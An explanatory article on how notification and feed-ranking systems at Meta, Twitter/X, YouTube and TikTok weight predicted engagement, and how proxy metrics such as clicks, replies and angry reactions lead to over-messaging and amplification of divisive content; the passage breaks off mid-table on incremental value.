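# Engagement metrics as targets in notification and recommender systems: over-messaging, side effects and user harm

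## How do notification and recommender systems decide what to send and show?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from far more than anyone could look through. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook and Instagram and choose the next clip in a video app. Notification systems decide whether an app should send a message to someone's phone, which message to send, and when. Both mostly work by predicting what the person will do, such as click, reply, share or keep watching, and favouring the items with the best predictions. The industry calls these recorded actions engagement.

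Engagement is only a rough measure of what users and companies want. Users want messages and posts that are worth their attention, and companies want users who stay for years. An app can't observe either on the day it sends a message, but it can count clicks. Much of the argument about these systems, from the number of alerts they send to the harm they may do, is about the difference between what they count and what people value.

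### One notification, from event to phone

In *How machine learning powers Facebook’s News Feed ranking algorithm* (2021), Facebook's owner, Meta, explains its feed through an invented user called Juan, whose friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run. The video could reach Juan as a notification or as a post in his feed. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025, describes the steps for the notification.

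Saanvi's post is an event that generates a candidate, a notification the system could send. The system drops candidates that Juan's settings rule out and runs what Meta calls integrity processes, which deal with problematic content. Some notifications, such as a comment on Juan's own post, then go straight to the notification tab inside the app. The system scores the others by type of notification, similarity to other items and fit with what Juan usually interacts with. It then uses predictions about Juan's behaviour to decide whether to send the notification within Facebook. It repeats the scoring and predictions to decide whether to send a push notification, which appears on the phone even when the app is closed. Finally, when Juan taps the tab, the system ranks new and recently seen notifications by score.

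Meta lists eight predictions:

- three estimates of how likely Juan is to click a push notification
- two estimates of how likely he is to turn push notifications off, one of them as the result of a push notification
- how likely he is to want the notification
- how likely he is to open the app after receiving it
- how likely he is to react to the content behind it

The inputs include how many notifications of this type Juan has clicked, how long ago he last used Facebook, whether he is using it now, and which version of Apple's iOS his phone runs. Even for predicting whether he wants the notification, the listed inputs are past clicks, recent activity and device type. Meta gives no weights for the eight predictions and no formula for combining them, so an outsider can't tell how many expected clicks would outweigh one expected switch-off.

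*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out Twitter's procedure in pseudocode. The system periodically goes through all users and skips anyone who has already had the day's maximum number of notifications. For each remaining user, it gathers candidate notifications, ranks them and picks one, and a filter then decides whether to send it. In one of the paper's baselines, a hand-made rule, the filter sends the notification only if the predicted probability that the user will open it exceeds a threshold. Twitter sorted users into six types by their past behaviour with notifications and chose a threshold for each type by experiment. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) presents a related rule, which applies one threshold for all users to a weighted combination of the extra visits a notification is expected to bring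 and the probability of a click.

Notification systems also decide when to send messages. Some plan each user's sending times in advance, which makes the messages less timely. Others, like Twitter's, have checked at fixed intervals whether to send one. According to *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026), long intervals lead to less valuable notifications and very short ones use too much computing power.

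### The same video in the feed

When Juan opens Facebook, the system first collects every post that his friends, groups and pages have made since his last visit, along with some older posts that he missed. In 2021 Meta said this came to more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average. Running a large model on every post takes a lot of computation, so a lightweight model first narrows them to about 500, a number that still appears in the June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Larger neural networks then estimate how likely Juan is to take each of several actions on each remaining post.

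Those probabilities have to become a single number before the system can sort by it. Meta's method in 2021 was a weighted sum:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is a predicted value for one action, such as a like, a comment or a share, and each w is that action's weight for that user. The result is the post's weighted score. Meta (2023) described the same construction for Instagram's Explore page, which it called a "value model", and subtracted a term for the probability that the user taps "see less". A 2026 copy of X's recommendation code also describes the For You feed's score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

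An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. A like counts 1 and a "see less" counts −20, and the two posts to compare are Saanvi's video and another friend's photo of a dog.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(see less) | Score if a comment counts 10 | Score if a comment counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Dog photo | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

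The dog post ranks first with the heavier comment weight and the video ranks first with the lighter one, even though Juan and the posts are the same. This is why the weights platforms have used matter so much, though outsiders know them only in some cases.

In the weighted sum, an action that a person rarely takes has almost no effect on that person's ranking, because its predicted probability is close to zero. Meta counted this as an advantage. It also applies to complaints, so for a user who hardly ever taps "see less", the negative term has little effect unless its weight is very large.

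A last pass adjusts the order so that, for example, Juan doesn't get several videos in a row. Explore uses the same kind of funnel on a larger scale, narrowing billions of items to hundreds. Its first-stage model uses less compute than the second-stage model and is trained to predict which items the second-stage model would rank highest.

### What is different about a notification

A feed only ranks items, so it would look the same if every predicted probability were twice as high as it should be. A notification is sent only if its probability clears a threshold, so the same error would make the system send messages it should have held back. *Push Notifications*, Yan's practitioner survey of such systems, describes how LinkedIn checked for this error. Its engineers divided the number of positive responses in a test set by the number the model had predicted, and aimed for a ratio of 1.

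The system can also send nothing, which O'Brien and colleagues noted may be the best choice, for example when it has nothing highly relevant to offer at that moment. Someone scrolling a feed has come looking for something, whereas a push notification may interrupt a person who has not opened the app. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues expected users to have little patience for irrelevant messages. Yan adds that the sender has to guess what the recipient wants without a search query or browsing session, and usually has room for only one item.

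Users can scroll past a dull post, but an annoying notification may lead them to disable notifications from the app, which Yan calls a "permanent loss of a channel". They can turn notifications back on, but the app can't send a push notification asking them to. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a less visible way to lose people, who may leave notifications on but learn to ignore them.

Companies know about this risk, but some of their publications show it more clearly than others. Facebook's list of predictions includes two about switching off push notifications. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* (December 2024) lists only the likelihood of a click, although Meta presents the list as a selection. Less than a year later, Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) acknowledges that models trained on clicks and time spent can keep choosing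 the same authors and the same kinds of content. Such notifications can come to feel like spam, and people become more likely to disable them.

### Why clicks and not satisfaction

Satisfaction is hard to record. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below the player, and users can answer with one tap. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that the question appears with only about 0.5% of video views, because asking interrupts people, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. These rates give less than one answer per 10,000 views.

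*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) contrasts clicks and watch time, which come from ordinary use, with ratings and questionnaires, which take extra effort from the user. Behavioural data also arrive quickly. Meta can retrain Explore's models every hour on what users have just done. A signal that takes months to appear, such as whether somebody still uses the app, is not much help for hourly retraining.

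Data on user behavior is hard to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that people may click by accident or buy something as a gift. A person who never clicked an item may never have seen it. Some users now deliberately click or avoid clicking to steer their feeds, which makes the data even harder to interpret.

Still, behaviour carries information about satisfaction. At Kuaishou, viewers who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they did with the average video, and dissatisfied viewers had engaged less. Only a small minority answered, however, and they may not resemble other viewers. On Facebook, Meta asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict the same for other posts. It adds these predictions to a set of more than 100 models, none of which it considers a perfect measure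 of value. Meta says it also consults surveys when deciding how much each action should count. Feeds therefore use more than clicks, but most of the data are behavioural, and surveys mainly adjust how the system interprets them.

### Proxies, side effects and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what somebody wants. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand chemistry uses exam marks, which it can measure, to decide who passes. Twitter's engineers used opened notifications as a proxy for valuable ones. O'Brien and colleagues said that opens were not the true objective, since a user may open a notification and get nothing from it.

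A *side effect* is a consequence of a system's choices that its objective does not count. For example, a navigation app that minimises driving time may route traffic down a quiet residential street, and the noise for residents does not affect its objective. If a notification system's score includes only clicks, a user's disrupted sleep is a side effect. The risk that a user will disable notifications is no longer a side effect once the system subtracts points for it, even if the deduction is small.

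*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it is made a target. A call centre may notice that its best staff handle the most calls per hour. If it starts paying by the call, staff have a reason to hurry callers off the line, and the number no longer identifies the best staff. Clickbait is the equivalent in a feed. It gets the click but disappoints users and, according to O'Brien and colleagues, erodes their trust. Theorists have worked out more formally when optimizing a proxy does damage. This risk helps explain why companies don't judge a system by its predicted scores alone.

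### How a team decides to launch a change

Suppose a team wants to lower Twitter's threshold *k* so that more notifications go out. It would run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new threshold or the old one and compares what the two groups do. In such tests, Twitter measured how many people log in each day, how many keep push notifications enabled (which it called reachability), and what share of notifications users open. A team might choose daily users as the main metric, the one it hopes to raise. Reachability could then be a guardrail metric, one that the change must not worsen even if the main metric improves.

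"Must not worsen" needs a precise meaning, because a small experiment will fail to detect almost any decline. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out how the music service Spotify handles this. For a main metric, which Spotify calls a success metric, the data must show that the effect is above zero. For a guardrail the team fixes a tolerance in advance, and the data must rule out a decline larger than that. Spotify's rule is to launch the change only if:

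1. at least one success metric has significantly improved;
2. every guardrail metric has passed its tolerance test;
3. no success, guardrail or other monitored metric has significantly deteriorated;
4. no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as the check that the two groups have the intended relative sizes.

In one example, a team tries to increase the minutes of music people play. It uses podcast minutes as a guardrail metric, in case the extra music displaces podcasts, and also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

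Adding guardrails makes a harmless change more likely to fail at least one test. If the change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrail tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or just under 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues propose designing each test with more statistical power. Under the simplest form of their rule, ten guardrails and an overall target of 80% require about 98% power on each metric. That takes more users or a longer experiment, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to use fewer guardrails.

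Experiments also set the weights inside the score, so the choice of main metric affects what the system rewards. Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) describes constant experimentation at every layer of Instagram's ranking, which also determines which notifications count as important. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta has partly automated the search for good values. Engineers specify which settings to vary, which metric to optimise and how far certain other metrics may decline. A program then looks for the best combination, sometimes for more than a month.

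A guardrail can only catch harm that a metric records during the experiment. Small permitted drops can also add up. If a team allows each launch to lower reachability by up to 0.5%, ten launches that each lower it by 0.4% would together remove almost 4% of the people the app can reach. Spotify's third condition guards against this only when each experiment is large enough to detect a 0.4% drop.

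## Which actions do real feeds reward, and what followed when the weights changed?

Twitter, now X, published the weights behind its feed in 2023 and a newer set in August 2026. Outsiders know about Facebook's and TikTok's formulas mostly from leaked internal documents. YouTube has explained why it twice changed the main thing it optimised, though without giving its weights.

### Twitter's weights in 2023

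On 31 March 2023, Twitter released much of its recommendation code, which used the weighted sum described above. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. He thought the weights were the most important part and said no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

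*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduce the weights that Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave to user actions. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with counted 75. Negative feedback, such as asking to see less of an author, counted −74, and reporting a tweet counted −369.

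A single weight means little on its own, because doubling every weight would leave the tweets in the same order. The ratios between weights are what matter, and they work like exchange rates. If the probability of action *a* falls, the probability of action *b* must rise by this much to keep the score the same:

rise in P(b) = (weight of a ÷ weight of b) × fall in P(a)

A reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. Raising the chance of a reply by one percentage point therefore added as much to a tweet's score as raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points. A 0.1% chance that the viewer would report the tweet subtracted 0.001 × 369 = 0.369 points from the score, which a 2.7% chance of a reply would offset (0.369 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 0.027).

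The weights multiplied predictions about what one viewer would do, and the formula didn't subtract anything for reports that other people had already made. So although 369 ÷ 0.5 = 738, one report did not cancel 738 likes.

The size of each weight also partly reflects how rare the action is. In notes published with the weights, Twitter said it originally set them so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve its platform metrics. Suppose people like one in 50 of the tweets they see and reply to one in 1,350 (both rates are invented). Likes then add 0.5 × 1/50 = 0.01 to the average tweet's score, and replies add 13.5 × 1/1,350 = 0.01. The two contributions are equal even though a reply has 27 times the weight of a like. The weights therefore show exactly how the system traded one prediction against another, but they are weaker evidence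 of how much Twitter's managers cared about replies.

Twitter also changed the weights soon after publishing them, apparently halving the value of a reply. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the first version in a file that accompanied the code. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes, in that version. In later copies, it was worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. Landian's article describes Twitter replacing an older set of weights, and Narayanan noticed that the file had already changed once. Twitter could change the weights without touching the code because the values in the main code were only placeholders, as *Engagement Weight Calculator* explains. Twitter didn't publish any test of how the change affected people's feeds.

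The formula left out other factors that affected the order of tweets. Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid service, by two to four. Narayanan warned against assuming that these accounts reached two to four times as many people, since reach also depends on how users respond to the tweets they see. Twitter also withheld the trained models, citing users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could calculate a particular tweet's score for a particular person.

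### X's weights in 2026

X published new versions of its code in January and May 2026, both without numerical weights. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that readers of the January version could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply in its favour, but not by how much. The May description gave the formula and listed 15 predicted actions.

The August release did include the parameters used to weight different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In the same report, X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves. Social Media Today repeated the main weights as Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson had read them from the code. Some of his figures are approximate.

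| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to a post | not listed | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quoting a post, or sharing it in a direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | part of negative feedback, −74 | −31 |
| "Not interested" | part of negative feedback, −74 | −43 |
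| Muting the author | part of negative feedback, −74 | −59 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Since 2023, X has cut the weight on a reply from 27 times the weight on a like to 10 times. The weight on a report shrank by a smaller proportion, so a predicted report now outweighs more replies than it did in 2023. A 0.1% chance of a report now takes 0.234 points off a post's score, as much as a 4.7% chance of a reply adds. In 2023, a 0.1% chance of a report offset a 2.7% chance of a reply. This comparison covers only the weights. X has also replaced the prediction model since 2023, and the new model may give quite different probabilities for the same post.

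This example uses invented probabilities to show how the change could affect a feed. A holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report. A political post has a 5% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report. With the 2023 weights, the political post scores more than twice as high as the photo (0.516 against 0.235). With the 2026 weights, their scores are nearly equal (0.158 and 0.150).

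The repository also contains a bonus for replies to friends. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, found that when two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for their original posts. If the holiday photo came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.150 to 0.300, well above the 0.158 for a stranger's political post. But X multiplies the bonus by the predicted chance of a reply, so the political post would gain even more if a friend had written it, rising from 0.158 to 0.908.

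X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said the bonus was meant to reduce ragebait, meaning posts that provoke angry responses. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait. People replied in anger and then saw more of the same. He said X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

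Bier's account of the cause is useful because he worked on the feed, and it fits other evidence. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used feeds collected in autumn 2024 and found that the posts people replied to often clashed with their stated values. The improvement Bier claimed is harder to accept. He didn't define ragebait or give any data, and his "15x" doesn't match the published settings, where the weight rose fourfold, from 5 to 20. He also said the feed no longer favours replies, but a predicted reply still has ten times the weight of a predicted like, even from a stranger.

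In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter didn't appear to predict whether users would pause on a tweet, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. The 2026 formula includes reading time, and the August code gives a weight of 0.004 to each second that X expects a person to spend on a post. Ten seconds add 0.04 points, as much as raising the predicted chance of a reply by 0.8 percentage points. A minute adds 0.24, almost half of what a like predicted with certainty would add. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that this is only arithmetic on the coefficients, and that the practical effect of reading time depends on the model's predictions.

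X adjusts each post's score after adding it up. It multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. If several posts by one author are candidates for the feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. X can also raise a post that few people have seen to around fifteenth place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. These rules don't depend on what the viewer is likely to do, so X can use them to limit repetition or help newcomers without changing the weights.

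The August settings are the most recent detailed weights available for a large social feed. But X can change them at any time, and outsiders cannot independently confirm that the live service uses them.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Leaked Facebook documents describe a change to the feed's weights and what the company's researchers thought its effects were. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning conversation with friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

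In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that likes, comments and reshares had declined during 2017, and that staff also worried that people who stopped interacting might eventually stop coming. This worry is compatible with a belief that conversation is good for users.

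Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or an RSVP to an event | 30 |

Facebook gave points to interactions such as likes and comments. A substantial comment was worth as much as 30 likes, whether it was a congratulation or an insult. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used the total to judge its own success, and the feed favoured posts that its models predicted would increase the total.

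Publishers quickly noticed the change. In 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of an article listing things that white people are guilty of saying. It had about 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on subjects such as self-care and animals were attracting few readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

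Political parties in Europe told Facebook something similar. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%, and blamed the algorithm. Facebook's researchers reported these conversations internally in 2019. They also wrote that the company's approach was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

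Reshares mattered because if Juan was likely to reshare a post, Facebook's models could also give it credit for the comments expected from Juan's friends and from their friends. Staff who worked on harmful content proposed removing this credit. Facebook removed it for civic and health posts in 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. According to an internal account of a meeting that April, Zuckerberg was willing to test the change on other subjects but would not launch it if it materially lowered the score for meaningful social interactions.

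Emoji reactions have a clearer record, which Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), also from leaked documents. In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. A staff member warned at the time that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

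In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that attracted a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Later that year, staff proposed giving different reactions different weights, but at the last minute Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide. In 2020 it cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each.

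Angry reactions were a small share of all activity. A 2020 document listed 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. With likes worth one point and angry reactions worth five, angry reactions would have added about 2.1 billion points, roughly 3% of the total from likes. They affected ranking because they were concentrated on certain posts. For example, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reaction would score 0.30, while a post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of an angry reaction would score 0.20. If angry reactions were worth zero points, the first post would score 0.10 and rank below the second.

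When Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. People were as active on Facebook as before. This was good evidence that the weight on angry reactions had been causing harm, and it weakened the concern that removing it would reduce engagement. But the published account doesn't give the size of the reductions, and Facebook adjusted other weights in the same period.

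Facebook disputed the broader account. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told reporters that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track them down. A spokesperson said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that it was illogical to accuse the company of promoting anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside angry content. He also said Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing people would spend less time on the site.

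The leaked documents don't establish that Facebook intended to make people angry, and these replies answer that charge. They are less effective against the criticism that the score rewarded anger anyway and that Facebook was slow to act on its staff's warnings. The documents are good evidence of the weights, the warnings and the delays.

The evidence that the 2018 change made publishers and parties more negative is weaker. It consists mostly of what they told Facebook, and they had reasons to blame the algorithm for their own choices. Parties might also have become more negative because an election was coming. An ordinary A/B test could not settle this, because a party writes the same posts for everybody. If it writes angrier posts in response to a new formula, users in both groups see them. The test can measure how the formula affects which existing posts users see, but it will miss much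 of the change in what people write. Randomised studies of how feeds affect their users have the same limit.

The 2018 points are out of date. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Meta's current public descriptions of the feed list many predictions but not their weights.

### YouTube's change from views to viewing time

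YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click still counted as a view even if the disappointed viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 YouTube made watch time its main measure. According to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), the company reasoned that people who watched more were probably happier with what they had found. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%.

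Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, explained how to build watch time into the ranking model in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained the model on videos that users had been shown, some of which they had clicked. Each unclicked video counted once in training, while each clicked video counted in proportion to the time the user spent watching it. The odds that the model learns are then:

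odds = total watch time ÷ number of unclicked showings

Since people click on only a small share of the videos they are shown, this is close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 100 clicks, and the people who click watch for ten seconds on average. The second gets 40 clicks, and they watch for two minutes on average. The first video ranks higher by click rate (10% against 4%), but the second ranks higher by watch time per showing (4.8 seconds against 1).

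Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who founded the monitoring group AlgoTransparency, argued that watch time gave an advantage to conspiracy theories. A viewer who comes to believe that the rest of the media is lying has a reason to stay on YouTube. The mechanism is plausible, and Chaslot had inside knowledge of the system, but Thomas and Uminsky give no measure of how much extra viewing such videos produced.

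In one week of April 2019, Chaslot gathered 84,695 YouTube videos and found that an unusually wide range of channels led to recommendations for a video from Russia Today, the Russian state broadcaster. He took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm. But the video had only about 55,000 views, so the many recommendations had not brought it a large audience. The data also can't show whether watch time was responsible for the recommendations, since YouTube was by then using other signals too.

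Goodrow wrote that YouTube made its next change because it had learned that people could watch a video for a long time without having a good experience. It began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It then trained a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have rated videos.

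YouTube added surveys to its older signals without replacing them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking model that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The model combined these predictions by weighted multiplication, with weights tuned by hand. Goodrow's 2021 account still lists clicks and watch time alongside survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube has never published how much a minute of watching counts relative to a predicted five-star rating, so outsiders can't tell how often satisfaction outweighs engagement when the two conflict.

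### TikTok's formula

TikTok's formula became public through Ben Smith's *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021) in the New York Times. Smith had obtained an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which the company's engineers in Beijing had written for non-technical colleagues. A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic. It gave the score of a video as:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

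Each P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the time TikTok expects the person to spend watching, and each V is the value TikTok assigns to that term. The equation is a weighted sum like Twitter's, with expected viewing time as an added term. According to the document, it is a simplified version of a more complicated equation. The Times did not report numbers for the V terms, so readers cannot calculate from the equation how many seconds of viewing were worth one comment.

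The document said the score's ultimate goal was growth in daily active users, which TikTok pursued through retention, meaning whether people come back, and time spent in the app. Chaslot, who read the document for the Times, concluded that watch time was central to the system. The formula includes watch time directly, but without the weights we can't check how much it mattered compared with likes or comments.

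TikTok's engineers also recognised that the highest-scoring videos could make a bad feed. They wrote that a user who keeps being shown the same kind of video, even one they like, will soon get bored and close the app. The weighted sum scores each video separately, so it doesn't account for how many similar videos the user has already seen. The engineers' suggested fixes included considering whether the user had already seen videos by the same author or with the same tag that day.

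## Why does maximising an engagement score lead to too many messages and wasted resources?

Scoring each item separately causes more trouble with notifications than with videos, because a person annoyed by one message may never see or read later ones. If the score counts only the response to the next message, sending it almost always scores higher than sending nothing.

### Every extra message has a small positive return

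O'Brien and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form for Twitter. Their objective is the expected value of

y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …

Each y is 1 if the user opens that notification and 0 if not. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later opens count compared with the current one. If γ is 0, only the current notification counts. Sending everything to everyone then maximises the score, because users might open even a poor notification but can't open one that Twitter doesn't send.

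Twitter tested something close to this in a 33-day experiment, removing its thresholds on predicted opens for some users but keeping the daily maximum. Those users received 16.8% more notifications and the share they opened fell by 12%, which implies only about 2.8% more opens (1.168 × 0.880 ≈ 1.028). If people opened the usual notifications as often as before, they opened the extra ones about a sixth as often. The number of daily users still rose by 0.41%, partly because anyone who opens a notification counts as a daily user.

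An invented example shows where sending should stop. An app has ten notifications it could send Juan today, and the *n*th one he receives brings 0.10/*n* visits on average, so the first brings 0.10, the second 0.05 and the tenth 0.01. Each one also carries a 0.05% chance that Juan disables notifications, which would lose the app 44 future visits. Each message therefore loses the app an expected 0.0005 × 44 = 0.022 visits. The last column of the table also subtracts 0.02 per message for the interruption, which burdens Juan and not the app.

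| Messages sent | Visits from the last message | Total visits today | After disabling cost | After interruption cost too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.106 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.208 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.228 | 0.118 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.293 | 0.073 | −0.127 |

With no penalty for users disabling notifications, the system sends all ten messages, since even the tenth adds to the total. With the penalty, it sends four, because the fourth message brings 0.025 visits, just above its penalty of 0.022, and the fifth brings only 0.020. Ten messages produce 41% more visits today than four do, but 39% less net value.

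Each of the last six messages loses more visits than it brings in, but a team that compared only averages would miss this. The ten messages bring in an average of 0.029 visits each, which is more than the average loss of 0.022, so the team would conclude that all ten were worth sending.

Once the interruptions to Juan count too, the best number of messages falls to two. Even if the app estimated the loss from disabled notifications perfectly, it could still send twice as many messages as would be best for Juan and the app together. The 0.02 is made up, and a real figure would be hard to obtain because apps don't record how much an interruption harms someone. Researchers at Microsoft tried to estimate this in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (posted online in 2013). They used a probabilistic model to infer what a person was paying attention to, and from that the expected harm of distracting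 them with an alert.

The best number of notifications also changes from day to day. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone following a breaking event, who may want many that day and far fewer on others. A fixed daily maximum can therefore be too low on one day and too high on the next.

### The costs come later

Suppose the app in the example sent the same number of messages every day. About 0.5% of people who get ten messages a day would disable notifications each day, compared with 0.2% of people who get four. After two weeks, the ten-message group would still be producing about 35% more daily visits from notifications. It would fall behind only after nearly four months, once enough people had disabled notifications. A team that compared visits in an ordinary two-week test would therefore choose to send ten messages a day.

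A guardrail metric that tracks people disabling notifications could catch the problem sooner, but only if the experiment is large enough. Twitter's test included versions with no thresholds and a higher daily maximum. Compared with the existing system, the number of people Twitter could reach by push notification changed by +0.08% with the old maximum, 0.00% with one more notification allowed and −0.08% with two more. O'Brien and colleagues read this as some evidence of harm from raising the maximum, but none of the three changes was statistically significant, so they could be noise. Daily users rose by a significant 0.41% to 0.50% in the same versions, so sending more looked like a success on those two metrics. Facebook has run a notification test for a year, which gives slow effects more time to appear.

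To see whether people learn to ignore notifications, O'Brien and colleagues counted how many in a row each user had opened or ignored, and compared the next response with that user's normal open rate. People who had just ignored several were less likely than usual to open the next one, and people who had just opened several were more likely to. They may be learning, but the authors point out that someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends would produce the same pattern without learning. The authors therefore tested several assumptions about how much of the pattern was causal.

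Ordinary logs can make heavy messaging look safe. A person who unsubscribes on Monday receives nothing for the rest of the week, so people who unsubscribe appear to have received few messages. Yan describes how Pinterest avoided this error by randomly assigning each user a weekly maximum number of messages and comparing unsubscribing by that maximum rather than by the number sent. To learn how unsubscribing affected activity, Pinterest measured how active people were in the fifth week afterwards. When Twitter chose daily maximums, it waited two months before measuring the outcome, because people might respond well to many notifications at first and become desensitised later.

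In *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, Jorge Mazal, a former product chief at the language app Duolingo, describes how the discount-voucher company Groupon learned too late that it was sending too many emails. Groupon long sent one email a day, until its chief executive let staff test a second. The test greatly improved the metric they were targeting, so they kept adding emails, up to five a day. Then the emails lost most of their effect, apparently almost overnight. Groupon's chief executive told this to Duolingo's chief executive, and Mazal passed it on without figures, so it is weak evidence of how large or sudden the loss was. Mazal also notes, independently of the story, that ending a test doesn't bring back the people who opted out during it. A company that keeps testing higher volumes therefore loses some of its audience even if it never adopts them.

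Duolingo adopted the rule "protect the channel". Staff could freely test the timing, wording and pictures of notifications, but needed a strong justification and the chief executive's approval to send more.

### Clicks from people who would have come anyway

Someone who clicks on a notification might have opened the app an hour later without it, so a click doesn't show that the notification made any difference. A notification's incremental value is the difference it makes compared with not sending it.

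Suppose Juan uses Instagram almost every day and Saanvi uses it about twice a week. The app can send one of them a notification. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Chance of a click | Active today if sent | Active today if not sent | Incremental value |
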